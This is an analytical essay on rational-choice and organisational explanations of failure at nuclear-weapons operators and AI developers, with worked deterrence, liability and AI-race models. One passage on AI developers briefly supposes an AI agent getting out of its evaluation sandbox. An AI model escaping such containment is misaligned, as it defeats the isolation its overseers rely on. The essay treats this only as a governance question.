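# Rational choice and organisational failure in the control of nuclear weapons and advanced AI

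## What it means to assume that an operator is rational

The rational-actor assumption is that an organisation behaves like one agent with stable goals that picks the best available option given what it knows. Strategists apply it to states with nuclear weapons when they argue that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. Lawyers and economists apply it to companies when they argue that a firm that must pay for the harm it causes will take more care. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same reasoning to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In each case the assumption is about an operator, meaning the organisation, and the people in it, that runs a dangerous technology day to day. A missile wing, the air-force unit that maintains land-based nuclear missiles and would fire them, is an operator, and so is an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

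Suppose that in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, A and B, A warns that it will answer any nuclear attack with one of its own. B's president believes the warning and, after weighing it, decides not to attack. But the president has already given field commanders the means to launch without a further order, in case an attack destroys the capital. One commander, cut off and under conventional bombardment, mistakes the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and launches. A's threat was credible and B's president responded sensibly, but nuclear war still began because the president no longer controlled the weapons. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability in this way when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

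### Four claims in one

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, set out what analysts assume when they treat a nation as a rational, unitary decision-maker. The nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and a single estimate of what would follow from each alternative. Alden (2017), in *Critiques of the Rational Actor Model and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describes much the same figure, an actor that ranks its goals and then selects the means that achieve them at least cost. Both descriptions stop at the moment of choice. In the model as Allison states it, whatever a government's representatives do about a problem simply counts as what the nation chose, so the launch by B's stray commander would go down as B's choice. For anyone who studies dangerous technologies that is the wrong place to economise. It is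 better to keep the decision and the deed apart, which gives four claims:

1. **Unity:** the organisation acts as one agent.
2. **Consistency:** its goals are consistent with one another.
3. **Information:** it uses the information it holds.
4. **Execution:** its members carry out its decisions.

Each part of the assumption can fail while the others hold. A hypothetical chemical plant has two backup generators and is safe as long as one of them is ready to run. On Monday the mains supply fails, neither generator starts, and the plant loses its cooling.

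Two departments might each look after one generator. Their heads want the same thing, know the same facts about the plant and have obedient staff. Each generator can be serviced on Monday or Tuesday, and both heads happen to pick Monday. A single agent deciding for both generators would have chosen different days, so unity has failed.

Or one manager is in charge of everything, but her preferences are inconsistent because they run in a circle. She prefers a quick service to a thorough one because it is cheaper, a thorough service to none because it is safer, and no service to a quick one because a quick one isn't worth the stoppage. She keeps changing her orders, her staff obey each one, and by Monday both machines are in pieces.

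A manager with settled preferences can still leave a plant without a working generator. In a failure of information, she takes one generator out of service and relies on the other, unaware that it failed its test on Friday. A technician's log in the plant's own files records the result, but nobody brings it to her. In a failure of execution, she has complete information and orders one generator serviced on Monday and the other on Tuesday, but the crew services both on Monday to finish before a holiday.

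Nobody in these histories decided that some other benefit was worth the loss of cooling. A heavier fine for such losses might still have helped by giving the manager a reason to read the logs and supervise the crew. Defenders of the rationality assumption rely on this indirect effect, but its strength in practice is an empirical question.

Unity also raises a philosophical difficulty. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, found that the work of the social theorist Jon Elster tacitly assumes that collectives have no intentions of their own. On that view, "the company wanted to launch early" is shorthand for what certain people in the company wanted. Such shorthand can still be accurate. Alden points out that rational-choice theorists have long recognised that decision-makers sit inside organisations. He quotes the sociologist Peter Abell,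 who says that organisations use control mechanisms to motivate members to pursue the organisation's objectives and coordination mechanisms to align members' actions with one another. Where both work well, the members together act as one mind might have chosen to act. Unity is therefore a matter of degree, and an organisation can gain or lose it.

Whether an operator is rational is hard to judge from outside. Allison imagines someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The observer will naturally assume that one player with a plan is making them, and may need several games to suspect that the player is really a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by its own procedures.

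### Thin and thick rationality

Calling an organisation rational can be a weak claim or a strong one. In *Rationality*, the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster describes a thin theory that defines rationality as consistency among a person's beliefs, among their desires, and between both of these and their action. The thin theory does not assess the content of the beliefs and desires. Elster's broad theory, which others call the thick theory, also requires sensible goals and well-founded beliefs.

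Economists have given the thin theory an exact form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lays out. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences like those of the plant manager, and meets two further conditions on how preferences behave when one mixes gambles together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

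V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here each x is a possible outcome, p is its probability and u(x) is how much the agent values it.

Suppose B's president is considering a first strike. He values holding fire at 0, an unanswered attack at 1, and an attack that brings retaliation at −9. If p is the probability of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, which exceeds 0 only when p is below 0.1. To find p, he multiplies the chance that A's leader orders retaliation by the chance that A's forces carry out the order. If he puts these at 0.5 and 0.9, p is 0.45 and the attack is worth −3.5. If he thinks A's crews would obey only one time in ten, p drops to 0.05 and the attack is worth 0.5. Deterrence therefore depends both on B's president believing that A's forces will obey their leader and on B's own forces obeying him.

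Under the thin theory, a president can be rational even if he arrives at 0.05 by wishful thinking while every intelligence report points to 0.45, or if he values the destruction of both countries. Deterrence fails against either president. The thin theory also allows a rational company to be sure, on poor grounds, that it will never have an accident, and the threat of a ruinous penalty for one does not deter such a company. Deterrence and liability therefore need a moderately thick version of the assumption, in which an operator's goals include survival or solvency and its beliefs roughly match the danger.

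A second weakness of thin rationality is that it is hard to refute. Allison describes the usual inference that if a nation performed an action, it must have had goals that the action served best. An analyst who can choose the goals after seeing the action can make almost any action seem rational. The assumption becomes testable when the analyst fixes the goals beforehand, or examines how choices change when an option's expected consequences change. Allison derives from the model the proposition that an actor is less likely to choose an option when its expected consequences get worse, which evidence can contradict.

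### Bounded rationality

In its perfect form, the assumption is that an operator has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can work out which option is best. No person can do this. In the 1950s, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this ideal with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people have. He named the result bounded rationality, in which people with limited time, information and attention make reasoned choices and settle for an option that is good enough. One of his examples was chess, which people play even though an exact solution would require examining more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

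Simon called the strategy of settling "satisficing". The chooser sets a threshold, the aspiration level, and takes the first option that reaches it. Suppose a safety manager will accept a test plan that misses at most 2 per cent of faults. She rejects the first plan on her desk, which misses 5 per cent, and adopts the second, which misses 1.8 per cent. She never reads a third plan, further down the pile, that would have missed 0.5 per cent at the same price.

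Scholars disagree about how far satisficing departs from the original assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many economists regard the satisficer as maximising once the costs of searching and calculating are counted. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with a bet on a remote digit of π. The bettor could compute the digit, but would be foolish to do so if the computation cost more than the prize. Economists who follow Milton Friedman add that a model may treat people as if they maximised, however they actually think. Simon wanted to know how people actually think, in particular how they search and what makes them stop.

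The two readings lead to different expectations about penalties. A maximiser with search costs responds to a higher fine by searching harder, whereas a satisficer whose current plan still meets the threshold may not respond unless the fine leads someone to raise the threshold.

On either reading, people still act for reasons and still give up options they can see are bad. Bounded rationality drops the claim that they choose the best option. It also drops part of the claim about information, since an operator uses only the information that somebody has time to attend to. Alden therefore lists it among the attempts to repair the rational-actor model. It does not repair the assumptions that an operator acts as a unit and that its orders are carried out, because sensible people with limited attention can still work at cross purposes, and a crew can still do something other than what the manager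 ordered.

### Who the operators are: nuclear forces

In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024. According to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space lie between the president and the weapons.

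The US Congressional Research Service describes how the president would order a nuclear launch. If warning systems detect an attack, an emergency call connects the president with the defense secretary and the most senior military officers, who assess the threat and explain the options. The president can choose a prepared war plan from a satchel that a military aide carries, or ask for a new plan if there is time. He then proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which directs the units that hold the nuclear weapons. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, which is an extreme case of bounded rationality.

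Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. The president has the authority, while the officers in the launch units, with their keys and the combinations to their safes, have the ability. Nearly all nuclear states say they divide this ability further with a two-person rule, under which no one can take certain steps alone. US military personnel must follow legal orders from a competent authority, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Lewis and Tertrais think the vast majority of officers would obey a launch order, though they mention a submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification before launching in peacetime.

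Even the best-known nuclear decision only loosely fits the assumption that a single leader decides. President Harry Truman wrote in his memoirs that the final decision on where and when to use the atomic bomb was his. The documents that Knight-Boyle cites show that the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, asked his deputy for a draft order. General Leslie Groves, the director of the bomb project, wrote it, Marshall and the secretary of war approved it, and it went out in their names. Truman could have stopped the bombing and did not, so he had real control over it, but less than the assumption suggests.

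Leaders demand that nuclear weapons always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that serve one aim can harm the other. Locks and codes guard against unauthorised use, but they may also stop a crew from firing after an attack has cut its communications. Giving launch codes to field commanders solves that problem but recreates the situation of states A and B. Lewis and Tertrais find that each nuclear state has balanced the two aims in its own way and shifted that balance over time. A rational agent can manage this trade-off if it decides how much of one aim to give up for the other, but US political leaders often declined to decide. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, wrote that military commands had been asked "to do the impossible" (quoted in the blog post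 *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). An operator under such orders starts with inconsistent goals, through no fault of its own.

### Who the operators are: AI developers

No one at an AI developer has an equivalent of the sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Different people make different decisions at each stage of the developer's work, and most of them do so inside a private company.

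In training, software adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until its outputs score well, first on predicting text and later on tasks such as writing code that runs. Executives commit the money and computing power for a large training run. Researchers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring rule, which determine much of what the model learns to do.

During evaluation, staff measure what the model can do, including abilities they don't want it to have, such as breaking into computer systems. They test for these unwanted abilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no route to the outside world. Safety teams usually choose the tests, engineers build the sandbox, and outside evaluators sometimes run their own tests.

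Senior executives decide whether to release the model to customers, typically on the advice of an internal safety group and under a safety policy that the company wrote. The stages overlap in practice. Developers test models while training continues and use them inside the company before release, so a model can do damage before anyone has decided that it is fit for the public.

Many current models also work as agents, running programs and using tools over many steps towards a goal that a person has set. An agent is not a member of the organisation in the way a launch officer is, and no court can fine it. If an agent gets out of its sandbox, the four claims apply to the people around it: who was responsible for isolating it, what they knew about gaps in the isolation, and whether the engineers built what their managers had asked for.

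When something goes wrong at either kind of operator, there are four competing explanations. The first is deliberate choice, in which leaders saw the risk and accepted it because they expected to gain more than they would lose. The second is routine, in which a unit followed a standing procedure, without making a fresh decision, in a situation the procedure did not fit. The third is the structure of the system, whose parts interacted in a way nobody had foreseen and too fast for anybody to step in. The fourth is drift, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. The first explanation supports the rational-actor assumption, but the other three do not all count against it. An accident that arises from the structure of the system can happen to an operator that satisfies all four of the assumption's claims, since the operator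 may use all the information it holds when nobody held the piece that mattered.

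## The view that operators weigh costs and choose their risks

People who defend the rational-actor assumption usually argue that operators, whether governments or companies, respond to what they stand to lose, so the prospect of a large enough loss will make even a poor decision-maker careful. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took this reasoning far enough to argue that the world might become more peaceful if more countries had nuclear weapons.

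### Waltz on high stakes

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) compared how governments go to war with and without nuclear weapons. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and little information, expecting an easy victory over Russia. The US president John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were far more cautious in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when each risked losing everything. A government can expect to survive defeat in a conventional war but cannot count on surviving a war with a nuclear power. It doesn't need a good estimate of the damage to see that danger, and it will look for a way to avoid the war whether it would lose two cities or ten.

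The example of states A and B shows why precise estimates matter less as the stakes rise. When B's president valued an attack that brought retaliation at −9, a wishful estimate of 0.05 for the probability of retaliation, p, led him to attack. If retaliation would instead destroy B as a country, and he values that outcome at −999, the attack is worth 1 − 1,000p, which is positive only if p is below 0.001. He then does not attack, even with the same wishful estimate of 0.05.

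Waltz therefore assumes only that rulers want to survive and notice when their survival is at risk. He cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who asked how governments behave in the presence of awesome dangers and answered "very carefully". In Waltz's view, nuclear peace depends on rulers' aversion to catastrophic risks, whether or not they are rational in other ways. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's review of a later edition of his work, nevertheless accused him of "rationalist fallacies".

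Waltz first cites the 35 years after 1945, in which the major powers fought no general war despite decolonisation, rapid technological change and many smaller conflicts. China and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies with a long common border, but dealt with each other cautiously. Waltz also considers rulers whom others called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya exchanged air raids with Egypt in 1977, but kept the fighting limited and let other Arab governments mediate. Neither man had nuclear weapons, so these cases show only that such rulers notice costs, which is the part of the argument critics doubted.

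Waltz then extends the reasoning from war to accidents. He argues that a deterrent force must survive an attack, be able to wait out a false alarm, and not go off by accident or without authority. He expects new nuclear states to look after their weapons. They have "every incentive to do so", he writes, because a warhead that strikes another country by mistake could bring retaliation. He adds that the United States, the Soviet Union and China kept control of their weapons in the early years, when their forces were crudest and relations among them were worst.

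This second step is weaker than the first. A handful of people decide whether to start a war, and they know what they could lose, but keeping warheads safe takes thousands of people over decades, most of whom never face a moment when the country's survival visibly depends on what they do. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his book-length debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan argues that more nuclear states will make the world less stable. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) summarises his reasons as accident, miscalculation and the biases of organisations, and notes that he has a theory of why complex weapons systems fail. The post calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

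The long peace doesn't settle the matter either. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have a 70 per cent chance of avoiding one for 35 years, and about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent, and that difference matters a great deal when the danger is this large.

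### How much care a firm will buy

Waltz's argument works only if the operator suffers from its own mistakes. A state that provokes a nuclear war will suffer terribly, but a company may not suffer in proportion to the harm it does, because it can lose no more than it owns.

Economists describe the choice of a company like this with a simple formula. The firm picks an amount x to spend on safety. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident happens, the firm itself bears a loss L. A rational firm picks x to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

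x + p(x)L

Suppose the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10), where x is the firm's spending on prevention in millions of dollars. With no spending the probability is 10 per cent, and each 10 million spent cuts the remaining probability by about 63 per cent. If an accident would cost the firm L million dollars, it spends until the last million reduces its expected loss by exactly a million, which is when 0.01Le^(−x/10) = 1, or x = 10 ln(L/100).

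Suppose an accident would do $10,000 million of harm. If the firm has to pay for all of it, the firm spends about $46 million on safety, and the probability of an accident is 0.1 per cent. If the firm owns only $1,000 million, bankruptcy limits its loss, L, to that amount, so it spends about $23 million and the probability of an accident is 1 per cent. The firm saves $23 million on safety, but the expected harm rises from $10 million to $100 million. If a conscientious manager insisted on spending the full $46 million, the firm's own expected cost would rise from about $33 million to $47 million, and the shareholders would have a reason to replace her. A firm with only $100 million to lose would spend nothing on safety.

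A rational firm can therefore be dangerous even when nobody in it has misread a gauge or ignored a warning. This firm satisfies all four claims of the rational-actor assumption, but it is ten times as likely to have an accident as it would be if it had to pay for the harm.

Economists call this the "judgment-proof problem". The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a large gamble may be worth taking for a company if the possible damages exceed its assets and bankruptcy can wipe out the excess. The Hamilton Project (2023) finds the problem acute in US natural gas, which has hundreds of small and medium-sized producers and where lawsuits deter less than in many other industries. Since the 1920s, the federal government has therefore required gas producers on public land to post a bond before they drill. The bond is money or a third-party guarantee that pays for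 the clean-up if the producer can't.

Insurance can also restore the incentive, but only if the premium depends on the risk. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell studied the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for accidents at US nuclear reactors. They argue that reactors would be safer if each owner's premium reflected its own plant's risk. When all owners pay the same premium, making a reactor safer doesn't reduce what its owner pays. Dubin and Rothwell also point out that an accident can cost the reactor's owner more than it costs the public, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did in 1979, whereas the Chernobyl accident in 1986 did enormous damage outside the plant. Owners therefore have good financial reasons to prevent an accident like Three Mile Island, but weaker ones to prevent an accident like Chernobyl.

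The same arithmetic applies to breaches of safety rules. Scholars of regulation call a firm an "amoral calculator" if it breaks a rule, without malice, whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, and obeys it otherwise. If skipping an inspection saves such a firm 2 million dollars and the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 20 million to deter it. A firm with assets of only 5 million can't pay that, so the regulator has to catch it more often or take away its licence.

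### Rivals who trade safety for speed

The firm in the example makes its choice alone, but competition can push rational operators into more danger than any of them wants, even when a disaster would wipe out everything each of them hoped to gain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Their model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team values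 a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, it adds ε to the probability of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

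s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 in equilibrium, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team then has a 25 per cent chance of building a working AI, compared with 50 per cent if both had chosen complete safety. Both teams can see this, but a team that was careful alone would probably lose the race. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and the enmity between them is halved, both choose complete safety.

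The maximum capability µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in skill usually decide the race. Doubling µ to 2 removes the danger for two teams that know nothing about capabilities, but it doesn't protect teams that know more. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

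| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak, since it can't win on skill. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can act safely only if its lead is large enough, because it has to drop precautions to stay ahead of a close rival.

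In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own, provided that skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private. Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know nobody's capability or everybody's, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

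The remedies differ from those for a single firm. Making a team pay for a disaster does not deter it further if a disaster already leaves it with the worst outcome it can get. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They also mention agreements for the teams to leave the equilibrium together.

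These results depend on the strong assumptions that every team knows how much danger each cut in safety adds, that all teams are equally hostile, and that a single winner takes the prize. Real developers know none of the quantities in the formulas. The model shows that rational rivals could end up in a race they all regret, and it identifies the conditions that make such a race worse. It does not establish whether AI companies behave this way, which is an empirical question.

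### Rational employees in an organisation that defeats itself

So far this section has treated each operator as a single decision-maker. Principal-agent theory instead applies the reasoning about costs to the people inside the organisation. A principal, such as an owner or a government, hires an agent to carry out a task. The agent has its own aims and knows things about the work that the principal doesn't. Even when both choose sensibly, the organisation can act against its own goals.

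Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in a product shortly before its launch. Reporting it would delay the launch and cost her company $1 million. Not reporting it would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million. The company would therefore want her to report the flaw. But she will lose a $20,000 bonus if the launch is late, and an accident would cost her a job worth $200,000 to her. The added risk to her job is an expected loss of only $2,000, so she keeps quiet, which by her own calculation leaves her $18,000 better off.

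A heavier fine for accidents would do little here unless it led the company to change the engineer's incentives. Even if the accident cost the company 2,000 million, her own costs and benefits would stay the same. She would speak up if audits caught one such silence in ten and led to dismissal, or if her bonus didn't depend on the launch date.

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, applied this reasoning to armed forces in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). Civilian leaders, the principals, choose how closely to monitor the military, their agent. The military chooses whether to "work", meaning to do what the civilians would want if they knew everything the officers know, or to "shirk". Even an energetic commander is shirking if he pursues his own idea of a good war plan and the civilians would have rejected it. The military's choice depends on how far its preferences differ from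 the civilians' and how likely the officers think it is that the civilians will catch and punish them.

Monitoring can also improve reporting without improving safety. Bizet (2017) tested a principal-agent model on records of significant safety events at French nuclear power stations. Overseers may watch troubled plants more closely, which would make monitoring look harmful, so he used a quasi-natural experiment to isolate its effect. Local monitoring made managers follow the guidelines on reporting events more faithfully but had no effect on the care they took over safety. Agents behave this way when the principal can see their reports better than their work. The number of reported incidents may therefore rise after a reform even though the plant is as safe as before.

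With the principal-agent account, an analyst can explain why an organisation ignores its own information, or why its members don't carry out its decisions, while still assuming that people weigh costs. But the analyst then has to know what each group of employees stands to gain and lose, which is harder to find out than a company's assets.

### Two tests

If operators weigh costs, they should take more care when carelessness becomes more expensive for them. A 2001 Texas law allows a good test of this. It required oil and gas producers to obtain a bond, in effect private insurance against damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based the premiums on each producer's finances and safety record. Starting in March 2002, the rule took effect for each firm when its annual operating licence came up for renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when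 the rule would reach them.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered start to measure the bonds' effects. Under the theory of limited liability, the rule should have changed the behaviour of small producers, who could previously escape large damages through bankruptcy, and had little effect on large ones. When the rule took effect, the share of producers leaving the industry in a year rose from 16.5 to 28.3 per cent among the smallest fifth and from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent among the largest fifth. Output at the smaller firms fell by about 5 per cent, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production.

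The environmental results, detailed in Boomhower's online appendix, support the same conclusion. Firms that left the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month for the state to deal with before the rule, and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) by about 69 per cent.

The figure for blowouts is less certain than the others. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared monthly totals for the whole state before and after the law. Using Louisiana, which had no such law, as a comparison, he estimated a fall of 51 per cent. The evidence from violations is stronger because he could separate firms by size. The American Economic Association reports that violations by small drillers dropped noticeably, while those by large drillers showed no meaningful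 change. A general improvement in drilling technology could explain this difference only if it had not affected the large firms.

Part of the improvement came about because the drillers with the worst records left. A regulator may not care whether bad operators reform or leave, but the difference matters more to someone studying how operators think. A careless firm that closes because it can't afford the premium hasn't learned to weigh risks any better.

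Later evidence suggests that firms also respond to liability by passing it on. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked transfers of wells between companies in four states. They found that companies often pass low-revenue wells to firms with lower revenues, and that the new owners are less likely to plug (permanently seal) them when production ends. The gap is 5 percentage points, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), and plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000. Large companies may transfer wells to avoid this bill, or simply because smaller companies can run old wells more cheaply. The Texas rule has not solved the problem of abandoned wells. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the state's bill for plugging and cleaning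 them up at a record $202 million.

The other test concerns nuclear power. Beginning in the late 1990s, as many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulated utilities could pass their costs on to customers, but the new owners depended on what they earned in the market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors alike.

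Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse, and Hausman's estimates suggest it improved. She found fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, lower radiation exposure among workers, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Other research had found that the sold reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points, so they apparently had fewer failures even though they ran more. Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built and each day of an outage costs its owner a large profit, so a safety problem that shuts the plant is expensive even if it harms nobody outside.

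Hausman's study and Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) give little support to the fear that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety, but only weak support to the claim that they made reactors safer. Unsafe events are rare, and Hausman describes her estimates as noisy. Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

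Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with the frequency of smaller events. Limited liability gives owners too little reason to guard against the worst accidents, and she thinks the good results depend on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. She also warns that owners may skip repairs on reactors close to retirement, because few future profits remain to protect. In the formula, L is large for a month's outage but too small for a disaster, and only outages have happened often enough to study.

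### Can any act be made to look rational?

The main objection to this view, already raised about goals, is that an analyst can also pick the incentives after the event. The analyst can explain a company's neglect of safety by the protection of bankruptcy, and generous spending on safety by the fear of an outage. An officer's disobedience can be explained by preferences that differed from those of his superiors, and his obedience by good monitoring. Before the sale of the US reactors, some policymakers predicted that companies seeking profit would ignore safety, while others predicted that the profit motive would improve the management of the plants. Both groups reasoned from incentives, so one of them could have claimed that the theory was right whatever the data had shown.

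Defenders answer that the analyst must predict, before incentives change, who will respond and in which direction. Boomhower's study meets this standard well. He found what limited liability implies, a large response from small firms and almost none from large ones. An equal change among large firms would have counted against the explanation. The reactor study is a less demanding test because the theory allowed for either result until someone calculated the cost of an outage.

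A test of this kind measures the effect of a change on many operators, but it can't show why a particular accident happened. About three-quarters of the violations remained after the Texas rule, and they could have come from firms that still found it cheaper to break the rules or from crews that followed a bad procedure without thinking about cost. An investigator would need evidence that somebody knew of the danger and accepted it before calling one of those violations a calculated risk.

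In mid-2026 the Trump administration proposed to cut the bonds for drilling on federal land by more than 90 per cent, according to Oil and Gas Watch's *Trump Administration proposes shifting billions in well plugging costs to taxpayers* (2026). The cut may provide a further test of whether producers weigh costs as Boomhower's results suggest. If they do and the proposal takes effect, companies will abandon more wells on federal land, and small firms will account for most of the increase.

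## The view that routines decide what organisations do

Organisation theorists believe that much of what large organisations do comes from routines, or standing procedures, rather than from anyone weighing the consequences. If they are right, anyone who wants to predict what an operator will do should study its procedures before its leaders' goals.

### How a firm sets a price

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March developed the idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They built on Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality and asked how busy managers actually run a company. In their account, managers look for a new way of doing things only when something has gone wrong, and they look close to the problem first. If a pump at a chemical plant keeps failing, the engineers inspect the pump, then the latest change in how the crew runs it, and question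 the design of the plant last, if at all.

Cyert and March also thought that firms attend to conflicting goals one at a time. A sales department wants to fill every rush order, while a production department wants long, uninterrupted runs. The firm deals with whichever problem is pressing at the time, so nobody has to settle the conflict. An operator can treat output and safety in the same way, tightening its rules after an accident and loosening them after a missed target.

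Firms also rely on rules of thumb. "Use simple rules" is one of Cyert and March's three basic principles of choice, and their evidence for it includes a study of a department store. To set an ordinary price, the store's buyers divided an item's cost by 0.6 and moved the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $9 sold for $14.95. A computer model using this rule matched about 95 per cent of the prices in a test sample to the cent, without estimating what customers would pay. However, the buyers set prices constantly and could soon see whether goods sold, so the rule may have survived because it earned good profits. In that case, an economist could still say that the store behaved as if it were maximising profit.

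### Allison's three models

A few years later Allison applied these ideas to governments. *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book he expanded from his paper, explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. Model I is the rational-actor model. In Model II, the organisational process model, a government is a loose alliance of organisations whose routines produce most of what it does. In Model III, the governmental politics model, officials with different aims and unequal power bargain over policy, so the result may be one none of them intended.

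In Model II, leaders choose among the options that existing routines provide. China's leaders could consider entering the Korean War in 1950 only because they already had trained armies that could reach Korea. Leaders also depend on routines for information, because they learn of a problem only after some organisation has noticed it and reported it in its usual way.

An organisation's units carry out what they have rehearsed. Allison compares them to a football team in which the quarterback calls a play and each player performs the part he has practised, rather than doing what he thinks best or waiting for further instructions. Leaders can still change policy sharply by choosing which organisation runs which programme, and where. But they have little control over the details, and a programme written for a standard situation may be a poor fit for the current one.

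The best forecast is therefore that an organisation will do tomorrow what it is doing today. Next year's budget, for example, will be this year's with small adjustments. Allison expects dramatic change mainly after a disaster, during a long shortage of money, or when leaders who already want change get extra money. The Texas bonds fit none of these conditions, yet violations fell. This is evidence against a strict reading of Model II, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the bad drillers who closed down did not have to change their routines.

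His best-known example concerns the missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret, but its crews built the sites in a standard layout that American analysts could recognise from the air. LibreTexts' *Model II The Organizational Process Model*, a textbook account, traces the lack of concealment to procedures that Soviet crews used at home. On this explanation, the crews followed their usual procedures without anyone weighing secrecy against speed.

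Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, find this explanation interesting but accept that the Soviets may have had sound engineering reasons for the pattern. The photographs are consistent with both explanations. Evidence that the crews ignored an order to hide the sites would support the routine explanation, while records of engineers considering and rejecting another layout would suggest a deliberate choice.

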